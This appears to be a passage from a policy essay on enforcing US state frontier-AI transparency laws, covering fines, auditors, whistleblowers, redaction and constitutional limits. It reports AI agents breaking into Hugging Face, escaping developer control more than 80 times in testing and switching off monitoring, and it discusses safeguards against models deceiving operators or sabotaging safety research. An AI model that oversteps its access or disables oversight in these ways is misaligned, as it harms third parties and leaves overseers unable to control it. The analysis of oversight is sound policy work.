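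Frontier AI has no such register. Outsiders can see whether a released model has a transparency report, but not which tests the company ran. Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, a large developer must summarise the risk assessments it conducted under its own framework. It need not report a test that staff ran outside that framework and that went badly, unless leaving it out makes the rest of the report misleading.

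A legislature could borrow from the drug rules. Before final testing, a developer would file the tests it planned to run, the version of the model, and the result that would count as crossing a threshold. The state would keep the filing confidential until the model's release, then publish it with the transparency report. Developers also invent useful tests as they go, and they could label these as exploratory, as medical researchers do with analyses they add later.

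Like the journals, large buyers could enforce complete reporting. If government departments and the cloud companies that resell models refused any model with an incomplete report, its developer would lose sales at once, even without prosecution.

### How large a fine would have to be

Illinois can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation, the same as California's maximum, and up to $3 million for each later one, according to National Law Review. New York has the same maximums as Illinois. The European Union can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

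A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns about $95,000 a minute.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | About 10 minutes |
| Illinois or New York, repeat violation | $3 million | About half an hour |
| California, in an earlier draft of SB 53 | $10 million | Under 2 hours |
| European Union, 3% of revenue | $1.5 billion | 11 days |

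The bill analysis *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) lists the concessions made to the bill's opponents. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and exempted false statements made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

Whether a fine deters depends on the chance of having to pay it as well as on its size. For a company that thinks only about money, breaking the rule pays unless

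chance of being caught and fined × fine > gain from breaking the rule

If skipping some tests let the company release a model a week earlier, and the model added a tenth to its revenue, the extra week would bring in about $96 million. Ignoring the cost of running the model, that would be the company's gain. A $1 million fine wouldn't outweigh it even if the company were certain to be caught. If the chance of a fine were one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $960 million. The European maximum fine would be enough if the chance were above about 6%.

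Real companies that are caught can lose more than $1 million, because they also risk losing customers, staff who don't want to work for a lawbreaker, and court cases in which opponents can demand internal documents. But the drug trial record shows the risk of relying on a large maximum fine. At $10,000 a day, posting one trial a year late could have led to a $3.65 million fine, enough to hurt any university, but sponsors ignored the threat because nobody ever collected.

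A law could penalize missing reports and deliberately false ones differently. A missing report is easy to prove, so a modest daily fine could start automatically on a fixed date, and the company's name could go on a public list. Deliberate falsehood is hard to prove, so the penalty needs to be large enough to make up for the low odds of being caught. A fine set as a percentage of revenue does that for companies of any size.

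SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause covers only large developers. For example, a company above the computing threshold with $400 million in revenue is not large enough to be fined under the statute, even if it lies about its model's catastrophic risks.

### Auditors, and who chooses them

Outsiders cannot check many of the claims in a transparency report. An auditor with access to the company's records can find out whether staff ran a test on the date given and on the version that went on sale, and whether they left other tests out of the report.

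Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting January 1, 2028, or within 90 days of becoming one. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest. It judges whether the company has substantially complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must post a summary and a redacted copy and send both to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. A company can be fined just for failing to get an audit.

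California has done nearly the reverse, regulating auditors without requiring audits, in two laws that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, saying that industry can't be expected to "simply grade its own homework". But a developer can still assess itself, because neither law requires it to hire an outside auditor.

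Bauer-Kahan's law, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits in California of an AI system's compliance with state law. Mondaq (2026) lists the conditions. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the company in the previous 12 months. They must keep their records for ten years. In each report, they must give the scope, results and limitations, state whether the company followed its own safety standards, and propose remedies for any problems. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration.

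The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher grade of auditor, the independent verification organisation. To qualify, an auditor must show the state that it knows how to assess AI risks and choose the methods for doing so. It must then report each year on its standards, its governance and any funding that bears on its independence. Developers have an incentive to hire one because, if somebody sues over harm from a model, the fact that the company had it audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Nobody knows yet how much this will help developers in court. An executive order of September 18 sped up the preparations, and the state must now publish its criteria for the higher grade by May 1, 2027.

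The White House accord relies on promises. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies, including xAI's owner SpaceX, have each agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The commitment on board oversight is weaker. Reuters (2026) quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the January date to review compliance. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish and no penalty if they never do.

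| | Illinois act | California's two laws | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | It has promised to hire an auditor |
| Who vets the auditor? | The act sets conditions but no state credential | The state, through a register and a voluntary credential | Nobody named |
| What must the public see? | A summary and a redacted report | Details of the registered auditors | Nothing |

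Illinois's duty and California's register would work well together, and a state without existing rules should copy both. Even then, the company would choose and pay the auditor, and the best evidence on that arrangement is discouraging.

The Indian state of Gujarat required polluting factories to hire private auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there and published it in 2013. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Independent engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59% did. For about half of the 473 plants in the study, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central fund, and had engineers recheck some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under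 the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

The researchers made all their changes at once, so nobody can tell which mattered most. It is also easier to remeasure smoke than to recheck a judgement that an AI model is safe. But a second team could rerun a sample of an AI company's tests, or check that the records behind a claim exist. New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers for the cost of administering their AI laws. The same levy could pay for auditors assigned by the state, at about the same cost to each company as hiring its own.

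### Employees who report problems

Employees may know about tests that were never written down and that an auditor, who relies on what the company shows it, would miss. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to federal charges that included promoting Paxil for children, and paid $3 billion to settle these and other claims about its drugs. Several employees helped start the case by suing under the False Claims Act, which lets a person sue over fraud on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

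SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their company can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for complaints, send the person who complained monthly updates, and pass each quarter's complaints to every director not accused in them.

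If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that their report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. This rule is strong, but the remedies are weaker. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that they are limited to court orders and legal fees.

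Many people who would notice a false report fall outside the definition. An engineer who builds the training system or a member of the communications team may have no responsibility for incident risk. California's older whistleblower law still protects these employees when they report a breach of SB 53 to the authorities, but not when they report a danger that breaks no law. Contractors, who do a lot of the testing and data work at AI companies, were removed from the bill before it passed. None of these protections cover talking to a journalist.

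SB 53 also offers whistleblowers no reward. Under the False Claims Act, an employee can receive up to 30% of the money recovered. The same share of the maximum fine under SB 53 would be $300,000, which may be less than the value of the shares a senior researcher would lose by leaving a leading AI company. A legislature that wants insiders to come forward could add contractors to the definition at almost no cost, but rewards would matter only if the fines were larger.

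### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Outsiders who suspect a breach of SB 53's publication rules have to persuade the attorney general to act. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, tried to do so within six weeks of the law taking effect.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its own safety rules. The company couldn't show that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out. The Midas Project argued that the framework then called for safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, such as by deceiving its operators or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

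In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on the day of release, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that a reader could think the safeguards applied to any internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it meant them to apply only when the model can also work on its own for long periods, and that it saw no evidence this one could. But in the same section, it admitted that it had no robust test of that ability and relied on stand-ins. It also described its monitoring of internal use, which looked at the model's actions only afterward, as inadequate for the kind of safeguards report that the disputed rule would have called for.

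An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*) that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the law, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings of how well models work alone.

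OpenAI's admission that the wording could give the stricter impression gives Calvin some support, but it doesn't show that the company broke the law. The good-faith exception wouldn't settle that question, because it covers misleading statements, not the separate duty to follow one's own framework. A judge would have to decide what the framework required, and SB 53 gives no rule for doing so. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. A legislature could adopt that rule for safety frameworks in one sentence, which would give companies a reason to write more clearly.

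No judge has had to decide the matter. The attorney general's office wouldn't tell Nolan whether it was investigating the complaint, and has announced no action since. The public can't tell whether officials examined the complaint and disagreed with it, ran out of time or never opened it.

In September the Midas Project alleged at least three more violations. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the new legal requirements, and promised in it to place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control. The reports for the next three major releases contained no tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI again said that it was confident in its compliance, and that its older framework, which doesn't assess loss of control, remained the foundation of its approach.

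This complaint looks stronger because anyone can check whether a tier appears in a report. It also shows why a statute should require each company to name the single document that binds it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The state did sue OpenAI over its safety practices, by another route. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, four months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims.

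One claim relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests models, and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The other claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river. California courts have extended it to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from old houses, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to opioids.

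OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a larger number than it had published, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The company counted these cases itself, and most may have done no harm. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. The company's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major lab has found. In a statement to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July. No court has ruled on these claims.

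Neither reported claim is based on SB 53, the law California had passed a year earlier specifically for these companies. Bonta's public statements don't explain why, but the text of the law suggests several reasons.

SB 53 bans misleading statements only if they concern catastrophic risk or the company's compliance with its framework. A false assurance that a test environment was sealed off may concern neither. To enforce SB 53 against such a statement, the state would probably have to prove that the tests created a catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, and the break-in came nowhere near causing harm on that scale. The Unfair Competition Law requires only that the public was likely to be deceived.

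The state could instead have argued that OpenAI broke its own framework, as several experts thought it had. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported in July that the models appeared to have reached "critical", the company's highest danger level for cybersecurity. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought so on a plain reading. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's questions about it. But in such a case the two sides would first argue over which of OpenAI's two frameworks counted, and then over what the wording meant.

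The remedies may matter most. SB 53 provides only for a fine. The Unfair Competition Law lets a judge order a company to change how it works, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California wants the court to make OpenAI install monitoring and secure its test environments. The state is also asking for OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct.

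The old law's fine for a single violation is small, at $2,500 per defendant. Two hundred violations, proved against both of the named OpenAI companies, would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. But the total depends on how the judge counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, after the trial judge counted brochures and other communications one by one at $1,250 each. If every misleading statement to every customer counted, OpenAI could owe far more under the old law than under SB 53.

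SB 53 leaves other laws in force, so California could still add a claim under them. The state's Unfair Competition Law lets it treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice. Prosecutors elsewhere have fewer laws to choose from. In August, a coalition of attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026), and most of their states have no frontier AI statute to cite.

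Publication did play a part. NPR notes that the complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures. Bonta cites, among other admissions, the company's October report that its internal agents had been able to switch off monitoring. He could start from documents that OpenAI had put online, whereas Spitzer needed an internal memo to make his case against GlaxoSmithKline.

Other developers will have noticed that too, and their lawyers may advise them to publish less. To discourage this, courts could reduce penalties for companies that report a failure promptly and before anyone asks, and increase them when investigators find the failure themselves.

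In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, after opposing the original bill (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Two changes would have made the statute more useful in this case. The ban on misleading statements could cover anything a developer tells the public about its safety testing, whether or not the risk is catastrophic. The attorney general could also be allowed to seek a court order requiring a company to publish a missing report or correct a false one, in addition to paying a penalty.

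Enforcement would still depend on one busy office. Bonta's office was still building its capacity in November 2025, when he was planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Pollution law offers a backup, since the statute that created the Toxics Release Inventory lets private citizens sue a plant that fails to file its forms, after giving 60 days' notice. The Supreme Court weakened this in 1998, when it dismissed a group's case against a Chicago steel company that had filed its overdue forms before the suit began, although the group did get the forms.

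State courts don't have to follow the federal rules on who may sue, so a state could give citizens a similar right against AI developers. Citizens could sue only over missing documents, and the court could only order the company to publish them. Companies would object to a flood of lawsuits, and reasonably so for disputes about wording, but it is much simpler to check whether a required document is on a website. For other problems, the law could require the attorney general to answer a detailed complaint within, say, 90 days, stating whether the office will act and, as far as an investigation allows, why. The Midas Project would then have learned whether the office planned to act on its complaint.

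## Setting limits: trade secrets, security and constitutional objections

A developer that leaves something out of a published report will usually say that it would help an attacker, that a rival could copy it, or that people would stop speaking frankly if they expected the public to read it. Any of these reasons can be true, but a developer can also use them to hide something embarrassing. Operators of American chemical and nuclear plants, and European drug companies, have argued over these reasons for decades. A developer can also argue in court that the state has no right to make it publish at all.

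### Worst cases in a reading room

Every chemical plant that files a risk management plan must analyze a worst-case release. The company assumes that its largest container of a listed substance empties in still weather that keeps the cloud close to the ground. If the substance is a toxic gas, it assumes the release takes ten minutes. It then calculates how far a dangerous concentration would travel and counts the people who live within that distance.

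The first plans were due in June 1999, and the EPA intended to put them all on the internet. The FBI and the chemical industry objected, mainly because anyone in the world could then sort a national database by the number of people at risk. The EPA agreed to keep the worst-case scenarios off its website, but anyone could still have requested the whole set in electronic form under freedom of information law and posted it. In August 1999 Congress prevented this with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. The act also required plants to explain their scenarios to their neighbours, usually at a public meeting.

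The government then set up about fifty supervised reading rooms around the country. Visitors show identification, sign in and read the worst-case scenarios on paper. They can take notes but can't make copies. The limit is ten plants a month, plus any in the visitor's own emergency planning district. Residents can therefore find out about a nearby factory, but anyone searching for the deadliest plant in the country would need about 125 years to read the roughly 15,000 plans first filed.

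The drawback is that few people will make an appointment at a federal building, perhaps in another city, to read a document they can't take home. But the government could still publish totals. Officials disclosed that a worst-case release at any one of 123 plants could threaten more than a million people. The figure didn't reveal the plants' addresses to attackers, and members of Congress used it to argue for better security.

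Access to the rest of the plans has been much less stable. The EPA took them offline after the attacks of September 11, 2001, although they didn't include the worst cases, and private groups obtained and posted copies. In March 2024 the agency issued a rule requiring plants to give hazard information to anyone living or working within six miles who asked for it. It also put up a searchable public map of the plants. Under the next administration, it took the map down in 2025 and proposed repealing much of the rule in early 2026. The reading rooms, which are required by statute, have lasted since 2000. A legislature that wants the public to keep its access to AI safety information should write that access into the statute rather than leave it to an agency's website.

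The case also suggests that the danger depends on how detailed the published information is and how easily others can search it. An attacker learns little from a statement that a model gave novices real help with a pathogen, except which model to try. Publishing the prompts that produced that help is much more dangerous.

### Peer review behind closed doors

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. About every two years, a team of roughly twenty people, many of them from other plants, spends two weeks watching a plant's staff at work. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not make the grades public, but the industry's chief executives hear them at a private meeting, and the companies' mutual insurer uses them in setting premiums.

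The argument for secrecy is that people are more honest in private. A shift supervisor who expects a remark to turn up in a newspaper or a lawsuit will say less, and a visiting engineer will write a softer report. Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant where operators slept on duty, shows that a private review can still have consequences. In January 1988, with the plant shut, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) told the owner's board that the company's own management was to blame, and the president and the chairman soon left. It is an awkward example, though, because INPO had been unhappy with the plant for years without the neighbours knowing, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, not INPO, closed it.

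INPO also wrote reports on mishaps at plants and gave them to the commission on condition that it keep them confidential. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of Ralph Nader's advocacy group Public Citizen, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. In 1992 the full federal appeals court in Washington ruled by seven votes to four that the commission could withhold them. The court held that information a company gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the company wouldn't normally release it to the public. The majority worried that INPO would otherwise stop sharing its reports.

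The weak point in that reasoning is that the commission had the power to demand the reports. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, objected in her dissent that the company's own habits would now settle the question, when judges had previously asked what harm publication would do. In a 2019 case about food stamp sales, the Supreme Court went further and dropped the requirement to show substantial competitive harm, even for information that companies have to submit. A federal AI office could therefore refuse most requests for developers' files unless Congress told it to publish them. California's SB 53 similarly exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law.

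Outsiders can't test whether secrecy makes reviews more honest, because they can't read the reports. Secret reviews can also miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had been growing for years, and teams from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had visited in that time without catching it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors, whose reports are public, also missed it, so the case is evidence against relying on either kind of review alone.

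Frankness matters for AI developers as well. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of the evaluation nonprofit METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A company might not invite such testing if it had to publish every finding immediately. But INPO's reviews have consequences because a regulator can close the plant and an insurer can charge it more. A private audit that goes only to a committee of the developer's own board has no such backing. Confidential review makes sense as an addition to published reports, and the public could still learn who did the review, when, and how many of the problems the company has fixed.

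### How Europe decides what is a trade secret

A clinical study report is the full account of a drug trial. It often runs to thousands of pages and covers side effects in far more detail than a journal article. Drug companies used to treat the whole document as a secret. In 2007 two Danish researchers asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, for the reports on two slimming drugs. The agency refused, to protect the makers' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU bodies, examined the reports and found no commercial secrets in them. In 2010 the agency agreed to release them.

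Access to such reports changed what doctors knew about Tamiflu, a flu drug that governments had stockpiled. In 2014, after a long fight for the documents, researchers from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, concluded that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Britain had spent more than £400 million on its stockpile.

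Since October 2016 the EMA has published the reports on newly assessed drugs without waiting for a request. The procedure has three steps.

1. The company marks the passages it wants to hide and justifies each one.
2. The agency accepts or rejects each redaction. A passage counts as commercially confidential only if it isn't already public and releasing it could undermine the company's legitimate economic interest.
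3. The agency publishes the result. Anyone who registers can read it on screen, but people who want to download it must identify themselves and agree not to use it commercially.

In the first year the agency accepted about a quarter of the commercial redactions companies requested, affecting roughly 0.01% of 1.3 million pages. Companies separately remove details that could identify patients. The EU's highest court supported this approach in 2020. It refused to presume that a whole report is confidential and held that a company must show how releasing a particular passage would harm it.

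Checking claims of commercial secrecy takes staff. The European Medicines Agency suspended most publication at the end of 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and restarted in stages from 2023. Still, about three in four of these claims failed when someone outside the company checked them.

### Redaction without a referee

SB 53 allows a developer to redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the concerns behind the redaction permit, and keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has the same rule.

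These grounds are sensible, but nobody has to approve a redaction. The attorney general could demand the original in an investigation, but would first need some reason to suspect the redaction. "Trade secret" is also a broad term. In California it covers information that is valuable because others don't know it and that the owner takes reasonable care to hide. A company could argue that a failed safety test qualifies, since customers would pay less if they knew about it.

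METR has tried a partial remedy, in which an outsider reads the full version and tells the public whether the redactions matter. METR (2025) did this with an Anthropic report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work, and found the redactions accurately marked and, on balance, justified. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated in it that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions.

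From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR's staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They interviewed employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and forecasts for future models. METR's assessment of Anthropic (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised the team.

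Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed much of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions and to say whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

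Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group Says* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason is peculiar to this industry. If faster progress is itself the danger, explaining how to achieve it makes things worse. The argument is reasonable, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, since the same details would be very valuable to its competitors.

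It doesn't explain an earlier gap between the public and private versions of the risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put the central estimate just below two. The private version added that this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the company might plausibly be past two already. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

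Publishing "just below two, and possibly above" would not have helped a competitor. The summary left out that uncertainty, and rules on redaction don't cover such omissions. A statute could require a public summary to give the same conclusion as the private version, with the same degree of uncertainty. An outside reader who had seen both versions could confirm in a sentence that they matched.

### A test with three layers

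Most of these disputes become easier if a law allows options between publishing a passage and hiding it. Charnock and colleagues would share sensitive details of internal use only with regulators and trusted outsiders. They also distinguish the methods a company uses to shape a model's behaviour, which generally reveal no weakness, from the particular monitors and filters meant to catch violations, which might. A drafter could turn these distinctions into questions that a company has to answer for each passage it wants to hold back.

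1. Would the passage help somebody cause harm, or copy valuable work, more than what is already public? If not, the company publishes it, however embarrassing it is.
2. Would cutting a few steps or figures, or waiting six months, solve the problem? If so, the company publishes the rest now, or all of it later.
3. Can an outsider judge the company's main claim without the missing part? If not, a cleared reader must see it and tell the public whether it supports the claim.
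4. Would even a handful of readers add real danger? Then only the regulator sees it, and the published report says that such material exists.

| Layer | Who reads it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | A model's result on a biological weapons test, the company's threshold, and what it did when the model reached it |
| Cleared reader | An auditor, an evaluator or a vetted member of an oversight committee, bound to secrecy | How often the company's monitors missed a model's misbehaviour in tests, and how testers got past them |
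| Regulator only | A few officials with security clearance | The exact prompts that led a model to give a workable route to a pathogen |

The evidence behind METR's estimate belongs in the middle layer. A conclusion that important needs more than one cleared reader, because if METR misread the data, nobody outside Anthropic could notice. Two or three teams independent of each other would be a much better check, and Anthropic's secrets would still be reasonably safe.

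The company would propose a layer for each passage and the regulator would decide, as the EMA does. Secrets about AI models also become outdated quickly, so a redaction could lapse after two years unless the company justified it again. Security staff will object that every extra reader is another person to bribe or hack. Requiring people to read the material on the company's premises, without making copies, reduces that risk, as does keeping the most dangerous material out of ordinary state offices, which are probably not well secured.

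### When a state may compel a company to speak

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and it protects companies as well as people. Courts apply one of three tests to a disclosure law, and the choice of test often determines the outcome.

The easiest test for the state to pass comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio required lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to say that a losing client might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule. A state may make a business give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's aim and not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Under the middle test, from *Central Hudson* (1980), a rule on commercial speech must directly advance a substantial public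 interest and go no further than necessary. Under strict scrutiny, the state needs a compelling interest and the narrowest possible means, and it usually loses.

California lost in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A state law required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories, and what they did about them. X, formerly Twitter, sued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that these reporting requirements probably violated the First Amendment. The court applied strict scrutiny because the reports went beyond the terms of a sale and forced companies to reveal their opinions on contested political questions. It found that a general interest in transparency didn't meet that standard. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce the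 requirements.

AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data, is now the main constitutional test for AI disclosure laws. xAI asked a federal judge to block it, and in early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. He was inclined toward the more lenient *Zauderer* test, but applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but not the likelihood required for a preliminary injunction.

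xAI also argued that the law exposed its trade secrets and took its property without compensation. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that Bernal found the secrecy claim too general, since xAI hadn't shown what set its own datasets apart. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries. This is much the same standard that Europe's court applied to drug companies, and it leaves xAI free to return with better evidence.

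The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. According to Atkins's *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026), the judges seemed sceptical of the company and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the court had published no decision by November 28.

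The climate ruling, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, came nine days before that hearing and probably matters more for safety reports. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains how the court distinguished between two California laws.

- Companies probably can be made to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court treated this as commercial speech, and the rule passed the middle test.
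- They probably can't be made to report emissions by their suppliers and customers. Other people hold that data, so much of the reporting would be estimates.
- They probably can't be made to publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change. Those need predictions and value judgements on a disputed political subject, within a framework that the state prescribes.

The decision is preliminary, and others besides the business groups might want it reviewed. The panel split two to one, and National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that Judge Bennett, dissenting in part, would have blocked the emissions duty completely.

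By analogy, a law can most safely require an AI developer to disclose facts about its own conduct, such as which tests it ran, what they showed and how many incidents it had. The summary of catastrophic risk that SB 53 requires from large developers is more open to challenge, because it is a prediction about a politically disputed subject. California could reasonably answer that the company chooses its own method and summarises an assessment it has already made, so the state isn't telling it what opinion to express. It could also point out that the risk of a model helping somebody build a weapon is much more closely related to the product on sale than a forecast of future climate legislation is to most companies' products. I expect that answer to succeed, but not with much confidence.

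Drafters can reduce the risk of a successful constitutional challenge. Fixed fields for test results would be easier to defend than an essay on risk, and the legislature should record evidence of how customers, investors or officials use each item. A clause stating that each duty survives if a court strikes down another also helps. California's emissions law has one, but the trial court still has to decide whether the surviving part can be separated from the rest.

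### Washington's attempts to displace state law

A company that can't defeat a disclosure law in court may hope that the federal government will remove it. Only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress has given it, can override a valid state law, so President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, relied on pressure. It ordered the task force to challenge state laws, the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones within 90 days, and officials to deny states with such laws some federal broadband money.

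The Justice Department formed the task force in January, but by May 2026 the Commerce Department's review and related work at two other agencies had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes the privacy group EPIC's reply that the commission has no authority to do this.

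Lawsuits may have led Colorado to replace its 2024 act, which covered AI used in important decisions about people. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act, and on May 14, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement based mostly on notices. It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed.

The White House has also asked Congress to limit state regulation of AI. Under its March 20 framework, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children but "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026). That restriction would cover most of SB 53.

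In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed that states lose the power to regulate how companies build AI for three years. In return, large developers would have to publish a safety framework and the results of risk assessments under federal law. Independent auditors would check them every six months, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). As written, the proposal is stricter than any of the three state laws. But the federal duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, and states would then have to start again. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator who wants his own disclosure law, told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith reports. On the same panel, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade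 association, argued for a single national standard, partly because differing rules cost small firms the most.

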